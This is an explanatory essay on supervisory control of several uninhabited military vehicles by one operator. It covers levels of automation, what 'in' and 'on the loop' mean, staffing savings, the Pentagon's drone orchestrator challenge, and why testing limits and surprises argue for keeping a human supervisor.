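# Supervisory control of multiple uninhabited military vehicles: what it is for and why a human stays in the loop

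## Supervisory control, uninhabited vehicles and what "the loop" means

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, which many documents call "unmanned" or "uncrewed". People still operate it from a ground station, a ship or another aircraft, and one vehicle often needs several operators. The Predator and the Shadow, two American aircraft in heavy military use in the 2000s, each needed a crew of two (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*).

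Armed forces want to reverse this ratio so that one person directs several vehicles. Most also say that a human will keep control of important decisions, above all decisions to use weapons. Both aims depend on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation carries out the detailed control. The aims take effort to reconcile because every decision a person keeps takes attention away from the other vehicles.

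Much of the military research on the subject took place through two NATO task groups in human factors, the study of how equipment and human abilities fit together. HFM-078, which reported in 2007, reviewed the human side of uninhabited military vehicles in general. HFM-170, which worked from 2008 to 2011, studied the narrower problem of one operator supervising several vehicles. It staged 15 technology demonstrations in 8 countries, many of them live tests with real vehicles, according to Draper and van Breda's introduction to its report.

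### Sheridan's supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control while working on undersea teleoperators, which are vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank's long review, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), covered the tasks, hardware, software and human operator, with particular attention to people supervising machines that could do part of the work by themselves.

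To unscrew a nut from a bolt on the seabed under direct remote control, the operator moves a handle for every turn, and the vehicle's arm copies the movement and stops when the operator stops. Under supervisory control, the operator gives the instruction once. A computer turns the nut, pulls, measures the force on the arm to detect whether the nut has come free, and repeats until it has. The operator watches and takes over if the arm slips.

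*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as motors and rudders) and the surroundings. Closing the loop means measuring what is happening, comparing it with what should be happening, and correcting the difference. The broad sense also includes computers that only turn a person's commands into detailed actions, or condense data for a display, without acting on feedback.

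The difference matters once the supervisor stops watching a vehicle. Over ten minutes, a crosswind may push an aircraft off its route if it merely plays back a list of turns, but not if it corrects for the wind. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of aircraft she has, because she sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

The name "supervisory" comes from an analogy with offices and workshops. A supervisor gives general directives, and her staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for her. The more intelligent the staff, the less she has to be involved. One supervisor can direct many subordinates, whether they are people or vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy stressed this fanning out of control from one person and one computer to many low-level controllers. But the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once,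 so she depends on what her subordinates report.

The same authors divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring and making small adjustments, intervening, and learning from the experience. In an invented case that illustrates these steps, one operator supervises four surveillance aircraft over a stretch of border. All four carry cameras, and one also carries a missile.

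Before take-off she decides which roads matter most and splits the area among the aircraft (planning), then enters search areas, altitudes and no-fly zones (instructing). In flight she watches a map and the camera feeds, and occasionally shifts a search area slightly (monitoring). When a lorry turns off the road, she pulls one aircraft from its pattern to follow it (intervening). The next day she changes the pattern because a ridge had hidden one of the roads (learning). She makes small adjustments quickly, within the monitoring step, whereas lessons feed back into plans only at long intervals. The work comes in bursts and is mostly thinking, with no flying in the ordinary sense.

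### The nested loops of an uninhabited aircraft

Cummings and colleagues divided the control of an uninhabited aircraft into three loops, one inside another, which we can use to describe which parts of the job the operator has given away.

The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying. It controls attitude, speed and stability from moment to moment, and aerodynamics constrains it whatever the mission. The next loop is navigation, which involves following a route between waypoints, arriving on time, and staying out of no-fly zones and away from air defences. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload of cameras, other sensors and weapons. In this loop, somebody has to interpret what the sensors show and decide what to do about it, which takes judgement and experience.

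Health monitoring applies to all three. Somebody or something has to check that the engine, the radio link and the other systems are working within their limits. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an early set-up in which an operator compared 13 readings for each aircraft with a paper checklist. Each check took about five minutes per aircraft.

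The loops are nested because each outer loop depends on the ones inside it. If the aircraft stalls, its route and camera no longer matter, so whoever is running an inner loop must always attend to it first. A person who flies by hand has little attention left for the camera, and Cummings and colleagues attributed numerous Predator crashes to operators who got these priorities wrong. The number of vehicles one person can handle therefore depends heavily on which loops that person still has to run.

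Cummings and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments. For each one, they recorded the most vehicles one operator had controlled effectively and estimated how automated each control loop was. The table summarizes their estimates for one, two and four aircraft.

| Loop | One aircraft | Two aircraft | Four aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping it flying | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Navigation | Person | Person in one set-up; automation with approval in another | Automation, with the person's approval or a chance to veto |
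| Mission and payload | Person | Automation with approval where the person navigates; otherwise the person | Automation proposes, person approves |

The top row is the same in every column because every experiment had already automated the innermost loop, even with a single aircraft, although in 2007 some organisations still insisted that a human fly the vehicle. To control two aircraft, the operator had help with either navigation or the payload. With four, the operator had help with both. She approved routes instead of working them out, and made mission decisions with the machine's proposal in front of her.

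These cells are estimates, because Cummings and colleagues had to assign the degrees of automation afterwards to simulation experiments designed to answer other questions. The order of the loops is more trustworthy than any single entry, if only because we would expect that order given that the outer loops depend on the inner ones.

The number of aircraft one person can handle depends on which loop is involved, so a figure given without the loop means little. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft with improved displays, but could control the mission and payload of only up to three.

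### Ten levels of automation

"Automation with approval" and "a chance to veto" are points on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to people's tendency at the time to talk as if a system was either automated or not. Critics have since complained that it does not tell designers which level to choose, but it was never meant to. The table below paraphrases a restatement of the scale that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. The right-hand column adds the corresponding "loop" terms.

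| Level | What the computer does | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | in the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | in the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | in the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | in the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | in the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | on the loop |
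| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | out of the loop |

Level 5 is often called management by consent, and level 6 management by exception. A level applies to a task, not to a whole vehicle. The operator with four aircraft may leave stability to the autopilot at level 10, let the aircraft change their routes at level 6, and have software point out possible vehicles in the video at level 4, but insist on level 5 for the missile. Calling the whole arrangement "level 6" would hide the missile's setting, which is the one most people would want to know.

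### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person gives an input. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can stop or change what it does.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the difference between a person "in" the loop and a person "on" it is causal, although the prepositions suggest distance. When a person is in the loop, the process produces no effective decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, but she can divert it. This change falls between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, which shows it as just one more step.

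Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If she is looking at another screen when the armed aircraft proposes to fire, the aircraft will not fire at level 5 but will fire at level 6, even if her training, her display and the seconds she has to respond are the same in both cases.

Whether a person is in the loop does not depend on how carefully she looks. Baum and Laux note that a compulsory signature puts a person in the loop even when signing has become routine. A person who did not use her veto made no causal difference to that particular outcome, however alert she was. Baum and Laux therefore treat the causal position as usually necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. The person also needs the information, ability and authority to use that position.

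Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, apply the gate-and-switch definitions to groups of three or more uninhabited vehicles under a single command. In their account, a central control station can keep the operator in the loop for some functions and on the loop for the rest at the same time. In their example of a search-and-rescue mission, the vehicles run under supervision, but a person has to find the victim's exact position in the camera feed.

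"On the loop" also covers interventions at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when a person watches in real time and can step in at once, which is the classical case. It is asynchronous when she reviews logs later and can change only what the system does next time, and anticipatory when she sets limits before the system starts. All three could apply to the four aircraft. The operator can veto a new route as it appears, or review yesterday's routes and change the settings. If two aircraft converge, they may have to turn away from each other faster than she could react, so her only influence would be the minimum separation she set beforehand. For missions in which failure would be grave, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want the operator at least on the loop, ideally in real time.

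The boundary at the far end of the scale is less sharp than the table suggests. At level 7, the person learns of an action only after it is done. If the aircraft has changed route, she can order it back and lose a few minutes, but a report of a missile launch reaches her too late to be of use. A level-7 system therefore leaves a person control only over reversible actions, and the scale does not record whether an action can be undone.

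### Control loops and information loops

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses of being "in the loop". In a control loop, a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the parts that act, so her input changes what happens. In an information loop, she is only kept informed, as when a friend keeps her "in the loop", and isn't normally expected to act. They trace the control loop back to Sheridan's early diagrams of remote vehicles, and they object to using "human in the loop" as an all-purpose reassurance about software that makes decisions, because the person often has no way to send instructions back. Uninhabited vehicles do at least have a control loop, since the operator receives signals from the aircraft and sends commands back to it.

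The phrase is confusing partly because several fields have used it for different purposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human responses are used for further training. A military supervisor has both of the first two jobs. Authorising an attack requires a control loop, while noticing that an aircraft has begun to behave oddly also requires an information loop, which has to be working before the trouble starts.

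The confusion is most harmful in the phrase "out of the loop". In a debate about weapons, it normally means that no human can stop the machine. Human-factors researchers mostly use it for an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing, and Wilson and colleagues read the classic work on "out-of-the-loop" performance as being chiefly about information. Such an operator may still have all her formal powers. Conversely, an operator can be informed without being asked for permission. At levels 7, 8 and 9 of Sheridan's scale, the computer acts without permission, and the levels differ only in when it informs the operator.

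The operator with the armed aircraft can therefore be in one loop and out of the other. Suppose the missile cannot launch until she presses a button, but the video link is so slow that her screen shows only the label "hostile vehicle" and a confidence figure. She is fully in the control loop but barely in the information loop. If she instead had perfect live video of the lorry and no button, she would be in the information loop only, knowing exactly what the aircraft was doing but unable to prevent it.

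## What militaries hope to gain when one person runs several vehicles

NATO's terms of reference for HFM-078 described uninhabited vehicles as potential "force multipliers", meaning equipment that lets a force of a given size achieve more. *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), which contains the group's introduction and conclusions, gives the example of moving from three people operating one vehicle to one person operating three. This would increase the number of vehicles per operator ninefold.

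Armed forces hope to put fewer lives at risk, carry out dull tasks for longer, operate more vehicles with the same trained people, cut costs, cover wider areas and respond faster. Automation helps with each of these aims in a different way, and some of them do not require one person to run several vehicles.

### Dangerous and dull work

Researchers and officials often describe uninhabited vehicles as suited to "dull, dirty and dangerous" tasks. Draper and van Breda used the phrase in 2012, and Draper and colleagues had already valued the vehicles for watching an area persistently without risking lives. DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* describes plans by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, to hold competitions aimed at replacing "our troops in harm's way" with machines. The US Army tried out a driverless ground vehicle in its 2025 exercise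 Agile Spirit, and Joint Base San Antonio reported that a manager at Overland AI, which develops such vehicles, gave the same reason for using them.

Taking the crew out of the vehicle provides most of the safety benefit, however many vehicles each operator controls. If an enemy shoots down a Predator, nobody aboard dies, whether the pilot on the ground was controlling one aircraft or four. The ratio of operators to vehicles affects safety mainly when the enemy can reach the operators.

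Small drones put their operators near the enemy. According to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand 'commander's intent'* (2025), an American drone ambush takes four soldiers: one flies the drone, one stands guard, one carries the equipment and one sets up the antennas. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division called this "the wrong math". Launching four drones this way would take 16 soldiers. If one team could launch and direct all four, 12 of those soldiers could stay back.

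Dull work is a problem because an aircraft can stay up longer than anyone can concentrate. A Predator often flew for 24 hours, and StrategyPage (2009) reported that its crew had to change every four to six hours to avoid fatigue. Automation can take over the dullest part of the flying by holding the height, speed and search pattern for the whole flight.

The operator still has to handle the outermost loop, and much of that work is watching a screen where very little happens. Automating this task requires software that scans the video and alerts a person when something appears. Without it, an operator who no longer has to fly is still left with the tedious monitoring, and Draper and colleagues listed declining vigilance among the problems of highly automated vehicles.

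### More vehicles for each trained person

Needing fewer crews is the goal that depends most directly on supervisory control, and the US Air Force had a pressing reason to pursue it in the 2000s. The Air Force counted its patrols in "orbits", each being one aircraft kept watching over an area. SatNews reported at the time that the Air Force flew 11 Predator and Reaper orbits over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and 33 by May 2009, and wanted 50 by 2011. Each Predator had its own crew and ground station. General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" and wanted one crew to fly several aircraft.

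A force can also get more from its trained people by reducing the training each vehicle requires. Draper and colleagues expected some of the force multiplication to come from a broader pool of people able to operate the vehicles. They also complained that every manufacturer designed its control station differently, so learning one gave an operator little or no advantage on the next. In 2025 the head of the US Army's aviation procurement office described work on software that would give all the Army's uninhabited aircraft a common interface.

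Both ideas appear in Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to buy attack drones. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that its second phase will formally score the mental load on the operator. The aim is to find systems that help one person manage several drones, and the tests will deliberately include less experienced pilots. Their results should be more informative than those of elite pilots, who can make a badly designed system look good.

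The operator-to-vehicle ratio counts only the vehicles under control at the same moment, so the number of drones a force buys is a poor guide to the ratio it needs. In December 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) reported a request for some 300,000 drones. An operator can use up dozens of one-way attack drones in a week without ever controlling more than one at a time.

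### Lower cost

DIU's stated aims include cutting costs, but most of the evidence for savings concerns the price of the vehicle. McIntosh's soldiers were training on a drone they had built for $740 instead of commercial models that cost about $2,500. In 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as "consumable commodities", more like ammunition than aircraft.

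Uninhabited vehicles can still be expensive. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* describes a second track of development, which includes pilotless jet fighters projected to cost tens of millions of dollars each and vessels the size of a small warship.

When one person runs several vehicles, a military spends less on pay, training and housing. These savings matter more as vehicles get cheaper. Four soldiers cost far more than the $740 drone they carry forward, so letting the same four launch several drones would cut the cost of an ambush a good deal, while halving the drone's price again would barely change it.

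### Wider coverage and faster response

An operator with four aircraft over a border can watch four roads at once. With one aircraft, she could watch each road only a quarter of the time and might miss a lorry that passed while the aircraft was elsewhere. Automation lets her run all four by keeping each aircraft in its own search area while she attends to something else.

One vehicle can also extend the reach of another. In 2026 DIU asked companies for an uncrewed vessel that can patrol an area, loiter, track other ships, and carry, launch and control at least two drones. The drones could observe and strike targets well beyond the vessel. The operator would set waypoints and objectives for the vessel and its drones, in effect a small fleet.

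Additional cameras improve coverage only if a person or software examines the pictures they produce.

One person can save time by giving a single instruction that starts several actions in parallel. In a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, on 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds and almost simultaneously. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes the official video of the experiment. Three pilots would have had to agree who took which tank and then time their attacks by radio.

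Those seconds cover only the strike. Finding three tanks and confirming they are the right ones also takes time, and extra attack drones do not shorten it. The video's narrator said the leader drone identified the targets, but Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated them.

### One Predator orbit in numbers

Robert Taylor, a co-author of the NATO introduction, gave figures in a 2006 paper that we can use to work out how many staff one-to-many control would save. Keeping one Predator in orbit for about 20 hours took six crew, and the Royal Air Force unit that did it had 44 people in all. The British trade newsletter *Unmanned Systems Update* (BATTLESPACE Updates, 2006) identifies an RAF Predator unit of the time as 1115 Flight, based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

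Suppose three of the six crew are pilots and three are sensor operators, who run the camera. Suppose also that the unit grows in proportion to the number of orbits, and that each aircraft keeps its own sensor operator when one pilot takes over four aircraft. Four orbits would then need the following posts.

| Posts for four orbits | One pilot per aircraft | One pilot per four aircraft |
|---|---|---|
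| Pilots | 12 | 3 |
| Sensor operators | 12 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 152 | 152 |
| Total | 176 | 167 |

The change removes three quarters of the pilots but only nine of the 176 posts, or about 5 per cent. If all 176 people stayed, they could keep up 4.2 orbits instead of four.

Some of the assumptions behind this result are questionable. Three pairs covering 20 hours would work shifts of nearly seven hours, longer than the limit StrategyPage reported, so six crew members seems low. The RAF flew Predators leased from the US Air Force, so the figure of 44 may leave out Americans who also worked on the aircraft. Counting them would lower the percentage further.

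The result depends most on the assumption that the other posts grow in proportion to the number of orbits. A unit with four orbits does not need four commanders, and it may not need four times as many planners or clerks. If the number of other posts stayed at 38, the total would fall from 62 to 53, a saving of nearly 15 per cent. The true saving should lie between that figure and the one for proportional growth. The example also assumes that one pilot can cope with four aircraft, which depends on the limits of human attention and cannot be determined from staffing figures.

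The unit could instead need more sensor operators. StrategyPage described new software that let one pilot per shift handle up to four Predators, with up to eight sensor operators. If each of the four aircraft had two sensor operators on every shift, the unit would gain 12 sensor operator posts and lose nine pilot posts.

A saving of 5 per cent may still be worth having if pilots are the bottleneck. The 50 orbits that Schwartz wanted would take 150 pilots at three per orbit, but about 39 with one pilot per four aircraft. An air force that is short of pilots but has plenty of mechanics would be right to regard this as a large gain, even though the total number of people hardly changes.

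### What else would have to be automated

Even if software replaced all 24 crew members, the unit in the example would shrink by less than 14 per cent, because the other 152 of its 176 posts are outside the crew. Larger savings have to come from those posts.

Image analysis is the obvious candidate for reducing staff, since the work grows with every camera. The software would have to sort the video well enough for one analyst to cover several feeds. If it only drew boxes around vehicles and an analyst still had to watch every minute, the number of analysts would stay the same. Maintenance grows with flying hours, however capable the autopilot is. Aircraft that diagnose their own faults would reduce it, as would drones cheap enough to throw away, though these would move some of the work from the air base to the factory.

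Launching and recovering an aircraft requires people at the takeoff site. The Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance aircraft, can taxi, take off, fly and land automatically, yet the US Air Force has listed a remote crew of three for it: one pilot for launch and recovery, one for the mission, and a sensor operator. The Predator had no automatic landing. John Young, a former head of Pentagon procurement, blamed crashes on this, but Schwartz defended the decision to fit sensors first, saying troops on the ground needed them. The 2026 vessel challenge tests drone launch and recovery at sea, according to GovCon Wire.

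The four-soldier ambush team could gain more. An autopilot alone would remove at most one of the four jobs, but one guard and one set of antennas might serve several drones, so four people could operate four drones instead of one. The Predator unit gains little because we assumed that its support grows with each aircraft, whereas much of the ambush team's support is needed only once per site, however many drones it flies.

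### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The most prominent American attempt at one-to-many control in 2026 is a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which DIU (2026) announced on 13 January with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous weapons. The orchestrator is software between a commander and a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles. Breaking Defense described the existing model as at least one trained operator per drone, constantly directing it in all but the most basic tasks. The orchestrator is supposed to let one service member without special training direct a whole group.

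The software first has to interpret what the person says, types or enters by touch. It then plans how to divide the work among vehicles of different types, converts each part into commands its assigned vehicle can execute, and revises the plan as new information arrives.

The guidance to companies included sample orders that varied widely in difficulty. One order puts craft 1 to 5 in a slanting line to the left, which is a geometry problem. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders unless a threat crosses a named line. To obey it, the software must decide what counts as a threat, and the order does not specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line.

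According to NextGen Defense, companies had to supply only software, and it had to work with existing vehicles after minimal modification. The software also had to keep working when links were intermittent and show the operator accurately which vehicles she could still reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This last requirement is sensible, because a supervisor who wrongly believes she can recall a vehicle is worse off than one who knows it is out of reach.

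Earlier American trials were much less demanding. According to Defense One (2026), the Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, while its LOCUST event relied on choreography. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the new challenge was to run for six months in five phases, from software development to real-world tests, with target acquisition and eventually engagement in the later phases. Companies that failed a phase dropped out.

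The competitors took on different amounts of this work. Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), and The Decoder reported that they were collaborating on the entire project. OpenAI joined through two defence companies. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. Several defence officials wanted to limit all generative AI in the challenge to that role. The narrower role is safer, but a mistranslated order can still send the wrong vehicles to the wrong place.

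Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The evaluation focused on whether operators could give tasks to different vehicles, manage them and understand what the vehicles were doing in complex conditions. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who manages the Pentagon's uninhabited systems programmes, said that the work was building capabilities that "cut operator workload".

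The department did not say how many vehicles each operator controlled or report any measurement of workload. It will publish the results when the challenge ends. Ten months after the start of a competition planned to last six months, we know what the Pentagon wanted and roughly what it tested, but not how well anything performed.

### Does automation save people or move them?

Strasiser's claim about workload is hard to reconcile with the NATO group's 2006 conclusions. Draper and colleagues wrote that automation does not reduce an operator's workload as such. It may change the kind of work or even add to it, because the operator must monitor both the vehicle and the automation controlling it. They also expected uninhabited vehicles to require new jobs, occupations and units.

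The United States is now creating all three. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027, and new job categories for autonomy in each military department (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). He spoke of career paths for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters". Soon afterwards, the US Army ordered the creation of autonomous units (Aviation Week's *Debrief*, 2026). Meanwhile, DIU was looking for about 100 drone pilots for a competition and setting up a standing registry of operators across the services (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*).

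None of this refutes the claim that automation reduces the need for staff. The American fleet is growing quickly, so it can need more people in total even if each vehicle needs fewer. A fair test would compare the number of posts needed for the same task, such as watching one area for 20 hours, before and after automation. It would include the analysts, the mechanics and the people who maintain the software. Recruitment notices cannot provide that comparison, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that automation will shrink the force.

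The Army's new drone job, 15X, combines the separate jobs of drone operator and drone maintainer. This could save posts, but it demands more of each soldier, who has to fly and repair drones and also fight. The Army designed the job for service inside front-line units, and Major General Clair Gill told Defense One that these soldiers must be able to operate in the same capacity as the combat troops beside them.

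Officials often describe the gain as being able to reassign people. When DIU (2026) launched a $30 million challenge in May to bring driverless technology to military supply vehicles, it praised civilian driverless cars because they "free up human capital for other tasks". A lorry that drives itself frees its driver, but somebody still has to load it, guard it and recover it when it breaks down, and the driver is an obvious choice for that work.

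## Why unpredictable and dangerous missions call for a human supervisor

If saving staff were the only concern, a force would have reason to automate even the last operator's job. There are legal and moral reasons to keep a person involved in decisions to use force, and a practical reason that would apply even to an unarmed aircraft. Automation handles the situations that its designers or training data covered, but war produces situations that nobody anticipated, an enemy tries to create more of them, and a mistake can kill people.

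### Taylor's argument and its premises

Robert Taylor, whose Predator staffing figures appear above, argued in 2006 that people adapt to incomplete information and to context in ways that automation does not. This justifies a supervisor only if at least three premises hold:

- Missions produce situations that the automation's designers did not provide for.
- People handle more of those situations well than the automation does.
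- People can still do so from a control station, through a screen and a radio link.

There is good evidence that missions go beyond what their designers expect. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, describes troops using uninhabited vehicles in ways that the official requirements did not cover and the engineers had not anticipated. Planners had expected about 20 aircraft orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. Most of this experience came from wars in which nobody contested American control of the air. An enemy with fighters, jammers and hackers would add surprises that were rare in those wars.

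The claim that people cope better than machines was easier to defend in 2006, when vehicle automation largely followed written rules. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) compare such rules with learned models in *GURU*, where they describe a control system built by their company. Written rules fail in situations their writers did not anticipate. Learned models adapt to messy data, but they do not reliably stay within hard limits, and their failures are hard to foresee. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that people adapt and machines do not. People may still respond correctly more often in situations new to both, but this can vary by task and change with the next software release.

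The premise about the control station looks the weakest to us. A supervisor sees only what the sensors send her, and if the picture is too coarse to tell a rifle from a shovel, her understanding of context will not make it clearer. Draper and van Breda noted that she also has to judge quickly whether the vehicles' own decisions suit the mission's goals and priorities. She can judge this better than the vehicles can mainly when she knows something they do not, such as that a ceasefire began at noon or that shelling emptied a nearby town last night. Somebody could in principle give the software all of this information, but they would have to realise beforehand that it would matter.

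### What testing can and cannot cover

There are too many combinations of conditions for engineers to test the automation until no surprises remain. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark, whether the radio link is weak and whether there are animals on the road, give 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying each combination once in an hour-long live flight would take about 120 years of continuous flying. Every further condition doubles the total, so 40 conditions give about 1.1 trillion combinations.

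The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as wind, sun angle, vegetation, bystanders and enemy action, and puts the possible conditions and scenarios "in the range of billions to trillions of combinations". Older systems faced the same weather, but a human operator observed the conditions and adjusted the system to them. Without an operator, the system has to make those adjustments itself, and testers have to check them as well.

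Still, the large number of possible scenarios is a poor reason to give up on testing. The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine trillions of scenarios. Engineers can also reduce the number of flights they need by choosing them carefully. If no failure needs more than two conditions to coincide, eight flights are enough to cover every pair of the 20 conditions in all four yes-or-no combinations.

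The list of conditions to test may be incomplete. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learned from summer images and may behave differently once the leaves change colour. A million tests covering 20 conditions could all take place in July if season is not one of those conditions. A simulator has the same gap, because somebody had to decide what to put in it. Engineers can test an aircraft wing at a few speeds and use physics to calculate the rest. But the Department of Defense warns that a learned component may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts its outputs, so nobody knows how it will perform in scenarios outside the tests.

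An opponent makes matters worse because he can choose among the combinations. Suppose that 1,000 of the million make the software fail. If each mission's combination were picked at random, about one mission in 1,000 would fail. Engineers who flew 3,000 randomly chosen test missions without a failure could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. But that conclusion holds only if the combinations in real missions are picked the same way. An enemy who discovers a bad combination and can bring it about, perhaps with only a jammer, some paint or a herd of goats, will use it repeatedly, and the failure rate on those missions will approach 100 per cent.

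Software that keeps learning in service gives an adversary another way to interfere. According to the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), nobody can test such software exhaustively, because its behaviour changes with experience, and an adversary might "mis-train" it by staging misleading events. The guidebook's remedies include adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the system as an enemy would, and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system while it operates. Both help, but according to the guidebook, no single method produces enough evidence by itself.

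Nobody tests a human supervisor on a million combinations either, so the limits of testing are a reason to include her only if she and the software fail in different situations. Suppose the software mishandles one surprise in ten and she would mishandle one in five. If their errors are independent, both mishandle only one surprise in 50. If whatever makes the software fail also makes her fail, such as smoke in front of the only camera, both mishandle one in ten and she adds nothing. Much of her value therefore depends on how differently she judges from the software, and that value is lost if the control station shows her only the software's conclusions.

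### One surprise under three arrangements

In the earlier example, one operator has four aircraft over a border, and aircraft 4 carries the missile. Six hours into the flight, a column of 15 lorries and buses carrying civilians from a shelled town leaves the main road near aircraft 1. Within two minutes, aircraft 2 shows falling oil pressure, and aircraft 3 shows a mismatch between its satellite position and its other navigation sensors.

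The designers foresaw each event separately. An aircraft with low oil pressure goes home, one whose position is doubtful switches to backup navigation and holds, and two aircraft take a closer look at a column off the road. Nobody considered that if all three events occurred together, the armed aircraft would be the only one free to join aircraft 1 over the column.

| | Manual control of each aircraft | Full autonomy | Supervisory control |
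|---|---|---|---|
| People on duty | Four pilots, plus camera operators | None | One supervisor |
| The quiet hours | Four pilots fly search patterns | Software flies them | Software flies them and the supervisor monitors |
| The two faults | Each pilot deals with her own aircraft | Software follows the fault procedures within seconds | Software follows the procedures and alerts the supervisor |
| The column | A crew looks closely and warns the others by radio | Software classifies the column and sends aircraft 4 | The supervisor looks closely and keeps aircraft 4 away |
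| A likely failure | Crews coordinate slowly, or a busy pilot makes a flying error | Software misclassifies the column and nobody corrects it | The supervisor studies the oil pressure and notices the column late |

Manual control handles the surprise tolerably well, but it is expensive because the force must pay four crews through the six quiet hours to have them available for ten busy minutes.

Under full autonomy, the outcome depends entirely on whether the software correctly classifies what is on the lorries, which may be something its designers never showed it. If it recognises the mattresses and children, full autonomy may handle the situation best, because the software reaches the right answer sooner than a person could and nobody has to keep watch through the quiet hours.

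Because the procedures for both faults are sound, the supervisor can leave them to the software and think about the column. She has heard about the shelling, so she guesses who is in the lorries. She also suspects that a jammer caused the navigation fault, and routes aircraft 1 around the valley where aircraft 3 lost its position. When the column crosses the edge of aircraft 1's search area, she lets the aircraft follow. In the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, human oversight includes this kind of permission, so a person on the loop can allow actions outside the limits set in the design as well as stop bad ones.

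All of this assumes a competent supervisor with a good display and a few minutes to spare, and we could just as easily have written the example so that she fails.

### When supervision is the best of the three

Small changes to the story alter the ranking. If suspicious columns appeared every ten minutes over every road, she would never catch up, and a crew for each aircraft would do better. If the worst possible outcome were a wasted flight, paying her to prevent it would make little sense. If the column looked ordinary on every screen and triggered no alert, she would have no reason to intervene. And if the armed aircraft had to act within two seconds, she would be too late, a problem that needs separate treatment. Supervisory control therefore suits a mission when

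- routine work that the automation does well takes up most of the time;
- exceptions are rare, but serious enough to justify keeping someone on duty for them;
- the vehicle or the supervisor can recognise an exception when it occurs;
- enough time remains for her to understand it and act.

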